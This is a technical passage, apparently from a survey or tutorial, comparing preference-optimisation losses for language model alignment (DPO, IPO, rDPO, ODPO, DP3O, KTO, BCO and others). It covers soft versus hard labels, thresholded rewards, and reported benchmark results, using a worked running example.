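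The effect of hard labels depends on how they are produced. Human annotators would disagree about the near-tie, and the average of many of their hard labels would match the soft label. A program that always picks the higher score removes this disagreement, and more data cannot restore it. If the program labels all six pairs in the running example, the DPO loss is lowest when D has all the probability, for any β.

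### The objection to certain preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this a general objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability of winning. The log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. If people always prefer D to A, the implied score gap is infinite, and the optimal policy never gives A, however large β is.

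A small sample of annotators can all agree even when people in general don't. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. With only one label per pair, the sample can't show any disagreement.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is less vulnerable than DPO because its reward model underfits the labels. The model's scores stay finite even when the labels imply an infinite gap, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no reward model. By the same reasoning, using a reward model's soft labels keeps the protection, but converting them to hard labels removes it.

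Their remedy, IPO, replaces the log-odds with the win probability, which cannot exceed 1. The policy maximises its average chance of beating a response from the dataset, minus β times the KL divergence. In the running example, if the data come from the reference policy, A, B, C and D have average win probabilities of 0.31, 0.51, 0.70 and 0.84. At β = 1, the IPO optimum gives D a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the RLHF optimum. A smaller β would raise this figure, but the two objectives would still differ. A and B are one point apart in score, as are C and D, but C and D are closer together in win probability than A and B are.

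IPO trains on individual labels with squared regression and counts each pair in both orders. The target for the implicit gap is 1 when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. Swapping the order reverses the gap's sign, so the total squared error is smallest at a gap of 0.5, the fixed target that IPO sets for every pair. Replacing the hard label with p changes the target to p − 0.5, which is 0.45 for D and A and 0.05 for the near-tie.

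IPO has a unique optimum if the dataset covers exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that when the data cover only some responses, a policy can minimise the IPO loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference, because it can put the leftover probability on a response that the reference never gives.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted and IPO did not in a synthetic problem with a few possible actions. Results with language models are less consistent. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback. The starting model scored 6.84 on MT-Bench. Training with DPO raised the score to 7.40, while training with IPO lowered it to 6.50.

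### One smoothing rate for every pair

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε and trains towards a target probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. The implicit reward gap stops growing at 2.2 with ε = 0.1 and at 0.85 with ε = 0.3. Every pair gets the same soft label, so the labels contain no information about how much better the preferred response is.

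Wrong labels are common. *ROPO* (2024) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, and a finding that ten percentage points more noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, argue that cDPO handles such noise incorrectly. Their alternative, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

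$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips at rate ε, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. Suppose many annotators compare D with A, and a fault then flips 30% of their answers, so D wins 68% of the recorded comparisons instead of 95%. The correct implicit reward gap is 3, but DPO settles at 0.76. With ε = 0.3, cDPO settles at 0.29, because its smoothing has the same effect as a second round of flips. rDPO with the same ε recovers the correct gap.

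The correction needs more data. In the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, a noise rate of ε raises the error bound by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so reaching the same bound takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is about 6 times as many at 30% noise and 100 times as many at 45%.

An experiment on film reviews tested rDPO with GPT-2 Large as the policy and 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. On the noisy data, DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The test suits rDPO because the experimenters kept only pairs with a minimum score gap and marked the higher-scoring response as preferred before flipping labels, so all the disagreement in the data was error. In ordinary preference data, some disagreement arises because the two responses are close in quality, and treating it as error removes information that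 a soft label preserves.

### Letting the score gap set the label

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, object that a win probability does not measure how much better the winner is. Nearly everyone might prefer a summary without a typo to the same summary with one, although the difference is small. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the implicit gap inside the DPO loss:

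$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta s_\theta-\Delta_r)\big]$$

The offset Δ_r is an increasing function of the score gap, multiplied by a tuned constant. The derivation adds random noise to each implicit reward. DPO has no offset and maximises the probability that the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's, while ODPO maximises the probability that it does so by at least Δ_r. Training pushes harder on pairs with wide score gaps, but it keeps pushing the implicit rewards apart even after their difference exceeds Δ_r.

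Amini and colleagues compared reward and KL divergence together, which is the right test for the RLHF objective. They identified the Pareto frontier, the set of runs that no other run beat on both measures. On film reviews, ODPO produced all the runs on the frontier when the dataset had 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them when it had 7,500. On a task of avoiding toxic text, ODPO produced all the runs on the frontier with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, and 57% of them with 10,000.

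Kim and colleagues instead use a soft label, σ(γ × quality gap), in the cross-entropy loss. The constant γ converts ratings or votes into Bradley–Terry units, and they tuned it on validation accuracy. The exact optimum is the RLHF optimum for the original scores with β/γ in place of β, so tuning γ is equivalent to tuning the KL penalty and affects how far the policy moves.

Their method, MMPO, scored only slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench after training on UltraFeedback, with 6.10 against 6.09 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 7.53 against 7.40 for the 7-billion-parameter one. It helped more on SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers with user votes. The larger model scored 7.23 with MMPO but 6.49 with DPO, down from 6.84 before training. Kim and colleagues suggest that MMPO helped more on SHP because human preferences are noisier. They also sampled the Reddit pairs evenly across vote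 differences, so the data included many pairs with similar votes, for which hard labels are most misleading.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaces the winner's probability with a geometric average of both responses' probabilities, weighted by the soft label. The loser's probability is replaced in the same way, with the weights swapped. This multiplies the implicit gap in the DPO loss by 2p − 1, which is 0.91 for D and A and 0.10 for the near-tie. The method's initial pushes match those of soft cross-entropy, but its pushes never reach zero.

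The table compares the losses on the near-tie and on D and A, assuming the recorded winner has the higher score. The ODPO row uses the score gap itself as the offset, and the MMPO row uses γ = 1.

| Loss | Initial push, score gap 0.2 | Initial push, score gap 3 | Final implicit gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | no limit |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.2 and 2.2 |
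| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | no limit |
| ODPO | 0.55 | 0.95 | no limit |
| Soft cross-entropy (MMPO) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.2 and 3 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.05 | 0.45 | no limit |

### Why two tests of soft cross-entropy disagree

Furuta and colleagues also tested soft cross-entropy, which they call cDPO although its labels differ between pairs. Kim and colleagues found that this loss beat DPO, but it did worse than DPO in Furuta and colleagues' tests. On Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday plans, the policy's answers beat those of a larger PaLM 2 model 76.0% of the time with soft cross-entropy, 83.2% with DPO and 85.5% with geometric averaging. Soft cross-entropy fell further behind when Furuta and colleagues removed every pair with a soft label of 0.8 or more, which changed the rates to 68.6%, 84.8% and 86.9%.

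Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. On average, soft cross-entropy predicted most accurately which of two responses was better. But their tests used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, and a policy can fit the preference probabilities accurately yet still give a mediocre response the highest probability. They reproduced the effect in a toy problem with 100 actions, where much of the data came from a low-reward region.

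The running example has the same problem when β is large. At β = 4, the exact optimum gives A a probability of 0.30 and D 0.16, so always choosing the most likely response would return the worst one. The soft labels are correct, and the strong KL penalty causes the problem. Lowering β, or raising γ in Kim and colleagues' method, would favour D. Furuta and colleagues took their probabilities directly from a PaLM 2 model, without a scaling factor like γ. The conflict between the two papers may therefore be partly about how far the policy should move, and less about whether soft labels are better.

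### Distilling a preference model

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, combine human labels with soft labels from a model. Their method, DP3O, first trains a reward model on the preference dataset. This "teacher" then gives each pair a probability p̂ that the recorded winner is better. The policy trains on a mixture of the two labels:

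$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[q\log\sigma(\Delta s_\theta)+(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta s_\theta)\Big],\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Setting α = 1 gives DPO, and α = 0 uses only the teacher. Suppose α = 0.5 and the teacher's score gaps are correct. If a single annotator prefers D to A, the final implicit gap is 3.7. If the annotator prefers A, the human label and the teacher's nearly cancel, and the mixed label gives A a probability of 0.52. Averaged over many annotators, the target is α times the true probability plus 1 − α times the teacher's, so an accurate teacher leaves the correct optimum unchanged.

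The teacher reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, so it adds no information about what people want. It can still help by averaging out noise across similar pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters on randomly assigned labels. DPO memorised the labels and its training loss fell close to zero, while the reward model's loss stayed near the level of random guessing. This supports the argument that a separate reward model underfits and so protects the policy from label noise.

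Their variance lemma states that, for any fixed policy, the loss computed with the true preference probabilities varies no more between datasets than the DPO loss does. For one pair, the DPO loss takes one of two values, depending on which response won, and these differ by Δs_θ. The random label therefore adds a variance of p(1 − p)Δs_θ², which a true soft label removes. The corresponding variance in the push is p(1 − p), about 0.25 for the near-tie and 0.045 for D and A, so soft labels remove the most noise from close comparisons. The lemma applies to labels that vary between annotators. Labels that always name the higher-scoring response don't have this variance, but they introduce a systematic error.

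A real teacher is imperfect, so Zhang and colleagues also bound the policy's true expected loss R(π). With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(\pi)\le\hat R_{\mathrm{DP3O}}(\pi)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\hat V\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}\right)+O\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat p-p^*\|_2\big)$$

Here R̂ is the loss on the n training pairs, V̂ is its variance across those pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and p* is the true preference probability. Soft labels can reduce V̂, but the last term adds a penalty for the teacher's errors. DPO has no such penalty because α = 1. With a fixed teacher, more pairs reduce the variance term but not the penalty, so soft labels help most when data are scarce and the teacher is accurate. The analysis treats the teacher as fixed, although in practice it learns from the same pairs as the policy.

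### The controlled test

Zhang and colleagues tested DP3O in a setting where the true preferences were known. They trained a "golden" reward model from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used it both to relabel a set of Anthropic dialogues according to the Bradley–Terry model and to evaluate the results. The policy and the teacher were both Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, and the training set had 4,700 prompts.

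The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset. The last row is iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses and the teacher picks the winner and loser.

| Method | No added noise | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
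| cDPO | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 0.91 hours |
| rDPO | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% | 0.91 hours |
| d-DPO | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

Without added noise, DP3O was the best offline method. Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to iterative DPO, but it closed only half of the gap between DPO and the third iterative round. It took 42% less time. They take its gain as evidence that the separate preference model explains part of iterative training's advantage.

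Constant smoothing did worse than no smoothing. Both cDPO and rDPO used a rate of 0.3, close to the share of labels that disagreed with the golden model's scores. But these labels came from close calls, and a single rate cannot distinguish the near-tie from the pair D and A. When 30% of labels were flipped, which is the kind of error rDPO is designed for, rDPO beat DPO by 6 points. DP3O also beat d-DPO, the squared regression that Fisch and colleagues proposed, although both used the same kind of reward model. Sun and colleagues also found that the squared distance does worse than the KL distance.

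DP3O differs from DPO by adding a teacher and using soft labels. An iterative experiment isolates the effect of the soft labels. When the same type of teacher labelled newly generated responses, the third-round win rate was 72.7% with its hard labels and 74.3% with its probabilities. The 1.6-point gain from soft labels in this experiment is much smaller than the 4.7-point difference between DPO and DP3O.

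The noisy runs show that hard labels from an unreliable teacher can make the policy worse. With 45% of labels flipped, D would win only about 55% of the recorded comparisons with A. A teacher that fits these records gives a soft label of 0.55, which barely moves the policy, whereas its hard label treats the preference as certain. Iterative DPO uses hard labels and trains on the responses that the teacher ranks best and worst, where the teacher's errors may be largest. By the third round, its policy won only 17% of comparisons with the starting model, whereas DP3O's won 54%.

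### Larger models and less reliable teachers

The gains were smaller when Zhang and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length correction.

| Method | Mistral-7B, corrected | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, corrected | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 9.4% | 14.4% | 14.2% |
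| d-DPO | 16.6% | 12.3% | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| DP3O | 17.6% | 13.1% | 19.3% | 15.3% |

DP3O tied with DPO on MT-Bench for both models. Its average over six other benchmarks was 1.1 points higher than DPO's with Mistral and 1.8 points higher with Llama. Like DPO, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 28.1% to 23.5% with Mistral and from 46.3% to 43.3% with Llama. The comparison is less controlled than the Pythia test because the baseline results came from the SimPO paper.

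Hard labels lose little when most pairs have a clear winner. Furuta and colleagues found that soft labels in popular RLHF datasets cluster between 0.95 and 1, and they had to build new pairs to get a wider spread. Pairing the best of several responses with the worst also avoids near-ties. Short training also limits the harm from hard labels. At β = 0.01, the value in the larger DP3O runs, an implicit gap of 3 would require the log-probability ratio between two responses to change by 300. Training may stop well before that, so DPO may never overshoot on clear pairs, whereas a gap of 0.2 requires a change of only 20.

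Soft labels pass on errors in the size of the teacher's score gaps as well as in their direction. If a reward model adds 2 points for length, the near-tie's soft label rises from 0.55 to 0.90 when the better response is longer, while the hard label is 1 with or without the error. When the worse response is longer, the soft label gives it probability 0.86 and the hard label gives it probability 1. Human labels can correct such errors only if α is above zero.

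The teacher's accuracy and calibration both matter. Zhang and colleagues tested three teachers whose predictions did not exactly match those of the Mistral judge that supplied the true preferences, and trained the policy only on each teacher's probabilities. A reward model that picked the right winner 82.4% of the time led to a 77.1% win rate over the starting model. A smaller language model trained to judge pairs was right 68.3% of the time and led to a 74.8% win rate. The same small model with only a prompt was right 52.2% of the time, little better than chance, and led to a 70.4% win rate. Win rates rose with the teacher's accuracy, but the high win rate from the weakest teacher suggests that beating the starting model was too easy a test to show how much a bad teacher harms the policy.

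## What changes when scores are thresholded into good and bad?

Thresholding converts a score to 1 if it reaches the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't, which simplifies a single score much as a hard label simplifies a pair. Some feedback is already binary, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or whether a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In other cases, developers threshold a continuous score themselves, often because they don't trust its exact value.

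### The optimum for a 0/1 reward

The formula for the tilted distribution still applies, but exp(r/β) now has only two values: e^(1/β) for a good response and 1 for a bad one. Let p be the reference policy's success rate, meaning its total probability of giving a good response. Then

$$Z(x)=1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{1/\beta}/Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

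Every good response gains by the same factor. Good responses therefore gain probability as a group, but keep their relative probabilities under the reference.

In the running example, a cut-off of 2 makes C and D good, so p = 0.3:

| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | 0.4 | 0.264 | 0.137 | under 0.0001 |
| B (bad) | 0.3 | 0.198 | 0.103 | under 0.0001 |
| C (good) | 0.2 | 0.359 | 0.507 | 0.667 |
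| D (good) | 0.1 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.333 |
| Share of good responses | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.9999 |
| Average original score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 2.33 |
| KL from reference | 0 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.20 |

With thresholded scores, C stays twice as likely as D at every β, because it is twice as likely under the reference policy. The average original score therefore levels off at 2.33 as β falls. With full scores, D gets almost all the probability at β = 0.1. A full-score optimum with the same KL divergence of 1.20 would average about 2.59.

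### Choosing β from a target success rate

With a 0/1 reward, β has a simple meaning: the optimum multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). Dymetman uses this to link β, the base success rate p and the target success rate μ:

$$\mu=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

To reach 90% success from a base of 10%, β has to be about 0.23. From a base of 50%, it is about 0.45. The price of reaching the target is

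$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mu\log\frac{\mu}{p}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}$$

which can never exceed −log p. That ceiling is 1.20 in the running example and 2.30 for a base rate of 10%.

A single β therefore sets a different target for each prompt. At β = 0.23, a prompt with a base rate of 1% should reach 45%, one with 10% should reach 90%, and one with 50% should reach 99%. Dymetman suggests choosing the target rate instead of β, after estimating the base rate from a batch of reference responses.

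Another approach changes the objective so that β adapts to the prompt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses succeeds. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, replace the expected reward in the RLHF objective with pass@k and derive the new optimum. It is the ordinary 0/1 optimum with a separate coefficient for each prompt:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(x)=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-\mu)^{k-1}}$$

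where μ is the new optimum's own success rate on that prompt. With β = 1 and k = 4, a prompt with a base rate of 1% rises to 13%, compared with 2.7% under the ordinary objective. A 30% prompt rises to 45% instead of 54%, and a 90% prompt barely moves. The paper applies the adjusted coefficient to DPO as well, so the idea doesn't depend on online sampling.

### The conditioned reference policy, and collapse

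As β approaches 0, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on success, which gives bad responses zero probability and divides each good response's reference probability by p. Dymetman calls this conditioned policy the filtered model and shows that, of all policies that always succeed, it is the closest to the reference in KL divergence. The reward alone is not enough to determine it, because always answering C, always answering D and any mixture of the two all score 1.

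That is the ideal case. Dymetman argues that a real network, which can't represent the conditioned reference exactly, tends to collapse onto a few answers. The RLHF objective ranks policies by their success rate minus β times their KL divergence from the reference. When β is small, a policy with a slightly higher success rate ranks higher even if it produces only a few answers. A network can easily memorise one correct answer by giving all the probability at each position to a single token. To match the conditioned reference, it must assign the right probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge, and for some simple verifiers no model of this kind can do that.

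The network from the earlier comparison of forward and reverse KL must give A and D equal probability. At β = 0.1, the best policy it can represent therefore gives C a probability of 0.987 and D only 0.007, whereas the conditioned reference would give D a probability of one third.

Dymetman's experiment uses sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which holds for 9 of the 27 sequences and about 35% of the base model's output. The trained policy predicts the last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot learn the rule directly. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one sequence. The conditioned reference gives about 49% to the six valid sequences whose middle token differs from the other two, which the policy had nearly stopped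 producing.

The same network could have stayed much closer to the conditioned reference. The version that minimised the forward KL divergence kept its variety, but it produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. The collapsed policy was far more reliable in this example.

Dymetman presents the collapse argument as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee. The prediction matches reports that reinforcement learning with verifiers raises accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance of success over many attempts, sometimes below that of the starting model. Gradient descent at small β still collapsed when Dymetman gave the policy enough capacity to represent the target exactly, so limited network capacity is not the only cause. Starting from a solution for a more moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

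### Fine-tuning on passing responses only

Filtered fine-tuning discards the bad responses and runs supervised training on the rest. If the reference policy produced the data, this minimises the forward KL divergence from the reference policy, conditioned on a good response, to the trained policy. In the running example, the exact solution gives C probability two thirds and D one third, which is also the optimum for 0/1 scores as β approaches zero.

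Training has to keep the bad responses to reach the optimum for a larger β, giving each a weight of e^(−1/β) relative to a good one. This weight is 0.37 at β = 1 but only 0.00005 at β = 0.1, where dropping the bad responses hardly changes the target.

Like other weighted training, filtered fine-tuning never directly pushes down a response's probability. It leaves failures out of the training data, so the model learns from them only through their absence. The network that cannot tell A from D would answer C two thirds of the time and A and D one sixth of the time each, so it would still use D but give a bad answer one time in six.

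The make-up of the dataset also matters, as in other weighted training. A prompt with a 90% success rate supplies nine times as many training examples as one with a 10% rate, unless training first averages over each prompt's examples. With that averaging and new samples from the current policy, filtered fine-tuning follows the gradient of the log-probability of success, which is also the objective of the online method MaxRL. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to continuous rewards.

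### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also learns from the bad responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and become less sensitive to further changes the further they are from that point. KTO applies this to the implicit reward s_θ(y):

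$$\ell_{\mathrm{KTO}}(y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\mathrm{good}}\;\sigma\big(b-s_\theta(y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_{\mathrm{bad}}\;\sigma\big(s_\theta(y)-b\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}\qquad b=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reference point b is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. If an update makes many responses more likely without distinguishing between them, b also rises and the loss doesn't improve.

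Computing b exactly would require sampling from the policy, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and set the average to zero if it is negative. The estimate is biased, and every prompt in the batch shares it. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO in effect assumes the same partition function for all of those prompts.

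The size of a KTO update depends on how far s_θ(y) is from the reference point b. Up to constants, it is 0.25 when the two are equal, 0.045 when they differ by 3 and 0.007 when they differ by 5. Training therefore almost ignores a response labelled good that the policy has made very unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, but acknowledge that training may also neglect difficult but correct examples.

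KTO's minimiser differs from the 0/1 optimum, where the implicit rewards of good and bad responses differ by exactly 1, the gap between their rewards. KTO's loss has no such target. For any fixed b, moving probability from a bad response to a good one always lowers the loss. If each response always gets the same label, training moves the probability of bad responses towards zero at any β. If the data also follow the reference policy, the good responses balance at the conditioned reference, with C at two thirds and D at one third. There they all have the same implicit reward, and each gets a push in proportion to its probability. In this setting, β affects how quickly training approaches that point but not its location.

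The result is different when the same response can be labelled good by some users and bad by others. If a fraction q of users approve of a response, KTO with equal λ weights pushes its probability up without limit when q is above one half and down without limit when q is below, regardless of the size of the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues count following the majority as an advantage over DPO, which can leave the less popular of two responses more likely when the reference policy strongly favours it. But the KL penalty in the RLHF objective is designed to have that effect.

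The λ weights compensate for class imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of good examples be 1 to 1.5 times that of bad ones, so with ten bad responses for each good one, λ_good should be 10 to 15 times λ_bad. The weights also change how much approval a response needs when users disagree about it. If λ_good is 10 times λ_bad, KTO pushes up any response that more than 9% of users approve of, instead of requiring a majority. That may be reasonable if the dataset is missing good examples, but less so if users really do dislike most responses.

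Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, counting the winner of each pair as good and the loser as bad. The model scored 53.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO and 39.0% for the starting model. When they used only one response from each pair, KTO still scored 50.0%. On another dataset, KTO beat DPO with a Llama 7B model even after they discarded 90% of the good examples.

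In these tests, however, a response's label depends on the response it is paired with, not on a fixed cut-off. If we take labels from all six pairs in the running example, C is good twice and bad once, and B the reverse. The majority rule then raises C and D and lowers A and B, much as a cut-off at each prompt's median score would.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents BCO, a method that trains the policy as a classifier separating good responses from bad ones, with the implicit reward as its output. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy: −log σ(s_θ) for a good response and −log σ(−s_θ) for a bad one.

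They justify it by showing that this loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. For a good response y_w and a bad response y_l to the same prompt, multiplying out gives

$$\big(1+e^{-s_w}\big)\big(1+e^{s_l}\big)=1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}+e^{-s_w}+e^{s_l}$$

The logarithm of the left side is the classifier's loss on the two responses. The logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The last two terms are positive, so the classifier's loss is always larger.

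The bound can be loose. If s_w = −2 and s_l = −5, the DPO loss is 0.05 but the classifier's loss is 2.13. BCO therefore subtracts a shift δ from every implicit reward. This leaves the gap between the two rewards unchanged, and the extra terms are smallest when δ is the midpoint of the rewards, here −3.5, which lowers the classifier's loss to 0.40. In practice, Jung and colleagues use a moving average to set δ halfway between the average implicit rewards of good and bad examples.

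The formula implies that, with the shift, good and bad responses can lose probability together, as under DPO. The unshifted loss favours good responses that are more likely than under the reference model, whereas the shifted loss only needs them to stay above a midpoint that can itself fall. KTO's reference point, by contrast, cannot fall below zero.

BCO's loss bounds the DPO loss, but this does not make its minimiser the optimum for 0/1 rewards. When the labels are deterministic, moving probability from bad to good responses lowers BCO's loss at any fixed δ, as it does under KTO. If the data also follow the reference policy, the balance point among good responses is again the reference policy conditioned on the response being good.

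When the labels vary, BCO keeps information that KTO loses. Its cross-entropy loss is minimised when s_θ − δ equals log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of approval. If a user's chance of approving is a logistic function of a hidden score, those log-odds equal the hidden score minus a constant. The gaps between implicit rewards then match the gaps between hidden scores, and the policy reaches the full-score optimum, provided that δ has the right value for the prompt. Thumbs-up clicks from many users can therefore show how good a response is. A program that thresholds a proxy score at 2 always gives C and D the same label, so no amount of such data could show that D is better.

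The evidence on which loss works better is mixed. On a set of Anthropic dialogues, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved on the starting model only about half as much as DPO did. Plain cross-entropy also did worse than DPO, but adding the shift improved it considerably, and in some settings it then beat DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that replacing KTO's loss with a logarithmic one, as in cross-entropy, lowered its GSM8K score by 11 points. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for every method, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and report that it usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate.

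### Where to put the cut-off

With a higher cut-off, the responses that count as good are better but rarer. The last column of the table below gives the β at which the optimal policy produces a good response 90% of the time.

| Cut-off | Good responses | Base success rate | Average score as β → 0 | KL as β → 0 | β for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
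| 2 | C, D | 0.3 | 2.33 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 3 | D | 0.1 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.23 |

The simplest choice is one cut-off for all prompts. This suits scores with a fixed meaning, such as the share of tests passed, but not a typical reward model, whose zero point can differ between prompts. If every response to a second prompt scores 5 points higher than in the running example, they all count as good, so the exact 0/1 optimum for that prompt is the reference policy. Filtered fine-tuning would instead imitate whatever responses the dataset contains.

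Thresholded labels can depend on the type of prompt even when the rating scale has a nominally fixed meaning. Jung and colleagues labelled answers as good only if they had UltraFeedback's top helpfulness rating of 5. GPT-3.5's answers then split fairly evenly between good and bad on chat-style prompts, but far fewer were labelled good on question answering and other academic tasks. A classifier can therefore partly separate good from bad by recognising the type of prompt.

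BCO corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each bad example by the odds that its prompt came from the good set, estimated using logistic regression on embeddings from a small text model. On this dataset, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with plain cross-entropy won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5's answers. The shift alone raised this to 13.8%, the prompt correction alone to 14.8%, and both together to 16.2%. The correction also gives the least weight to failures on the kinds of prompt where the model nearly always fails.

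Using a separate cut-off for each prompt, such as the average score of its responses, removes the problem of the zero point. However, this requires several scored responses per prompt, and it labels some responses good even if all of them are poor.

A quantile cut-off counts a fixed share of the reference policy's responses to each prompt as good, for example the top 10%. Every prompt then has the same base success rate, so a given β sets the same target for all of them. The KL divergence also has the same ceiling for every prompt, which is 2.30 for the top 10%. QRPO's quantile rewards use the same idea but keep the whole ranking. A quantile cut-off is a poor choice for verifiable tasks, because it counts the best of ten answers as good even when all ten are wrong.

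### Class imbalance and noise near the cut-off

Class imbalance can skew BCO's shift, δ, as well as KTO's weights. Jung and colleagues define δ as the midpoint of the two class averages, which doesn't depend on class size. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, warn that estimating δ jointly over each batch lets the larger class dominate. If good examples average +1 and bad ones −3, the midpoint is −1, but the joint average of one good and nine bad examples is −2.6. They instead keep a separate moving average for each class.

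Ma and colleagues also correct for good responses with bad labels. They train a model to write like one user, counting that user's texts as good and other people's as bad, although much of what other people write would suit the user too. If a share α of the "bad" set is really good, the loss on truly bad examples is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{truly bad}}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled bad}}-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{good examples treated as bad}}}{1-\alpha}$$

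Training replaces a negative estimate with zero, because a flexible model could otherwise exploit it. The same correction could apply when a strict cut-off rejects many acceptable responses, if α can be estimated and those responses resemble the ones that passed.

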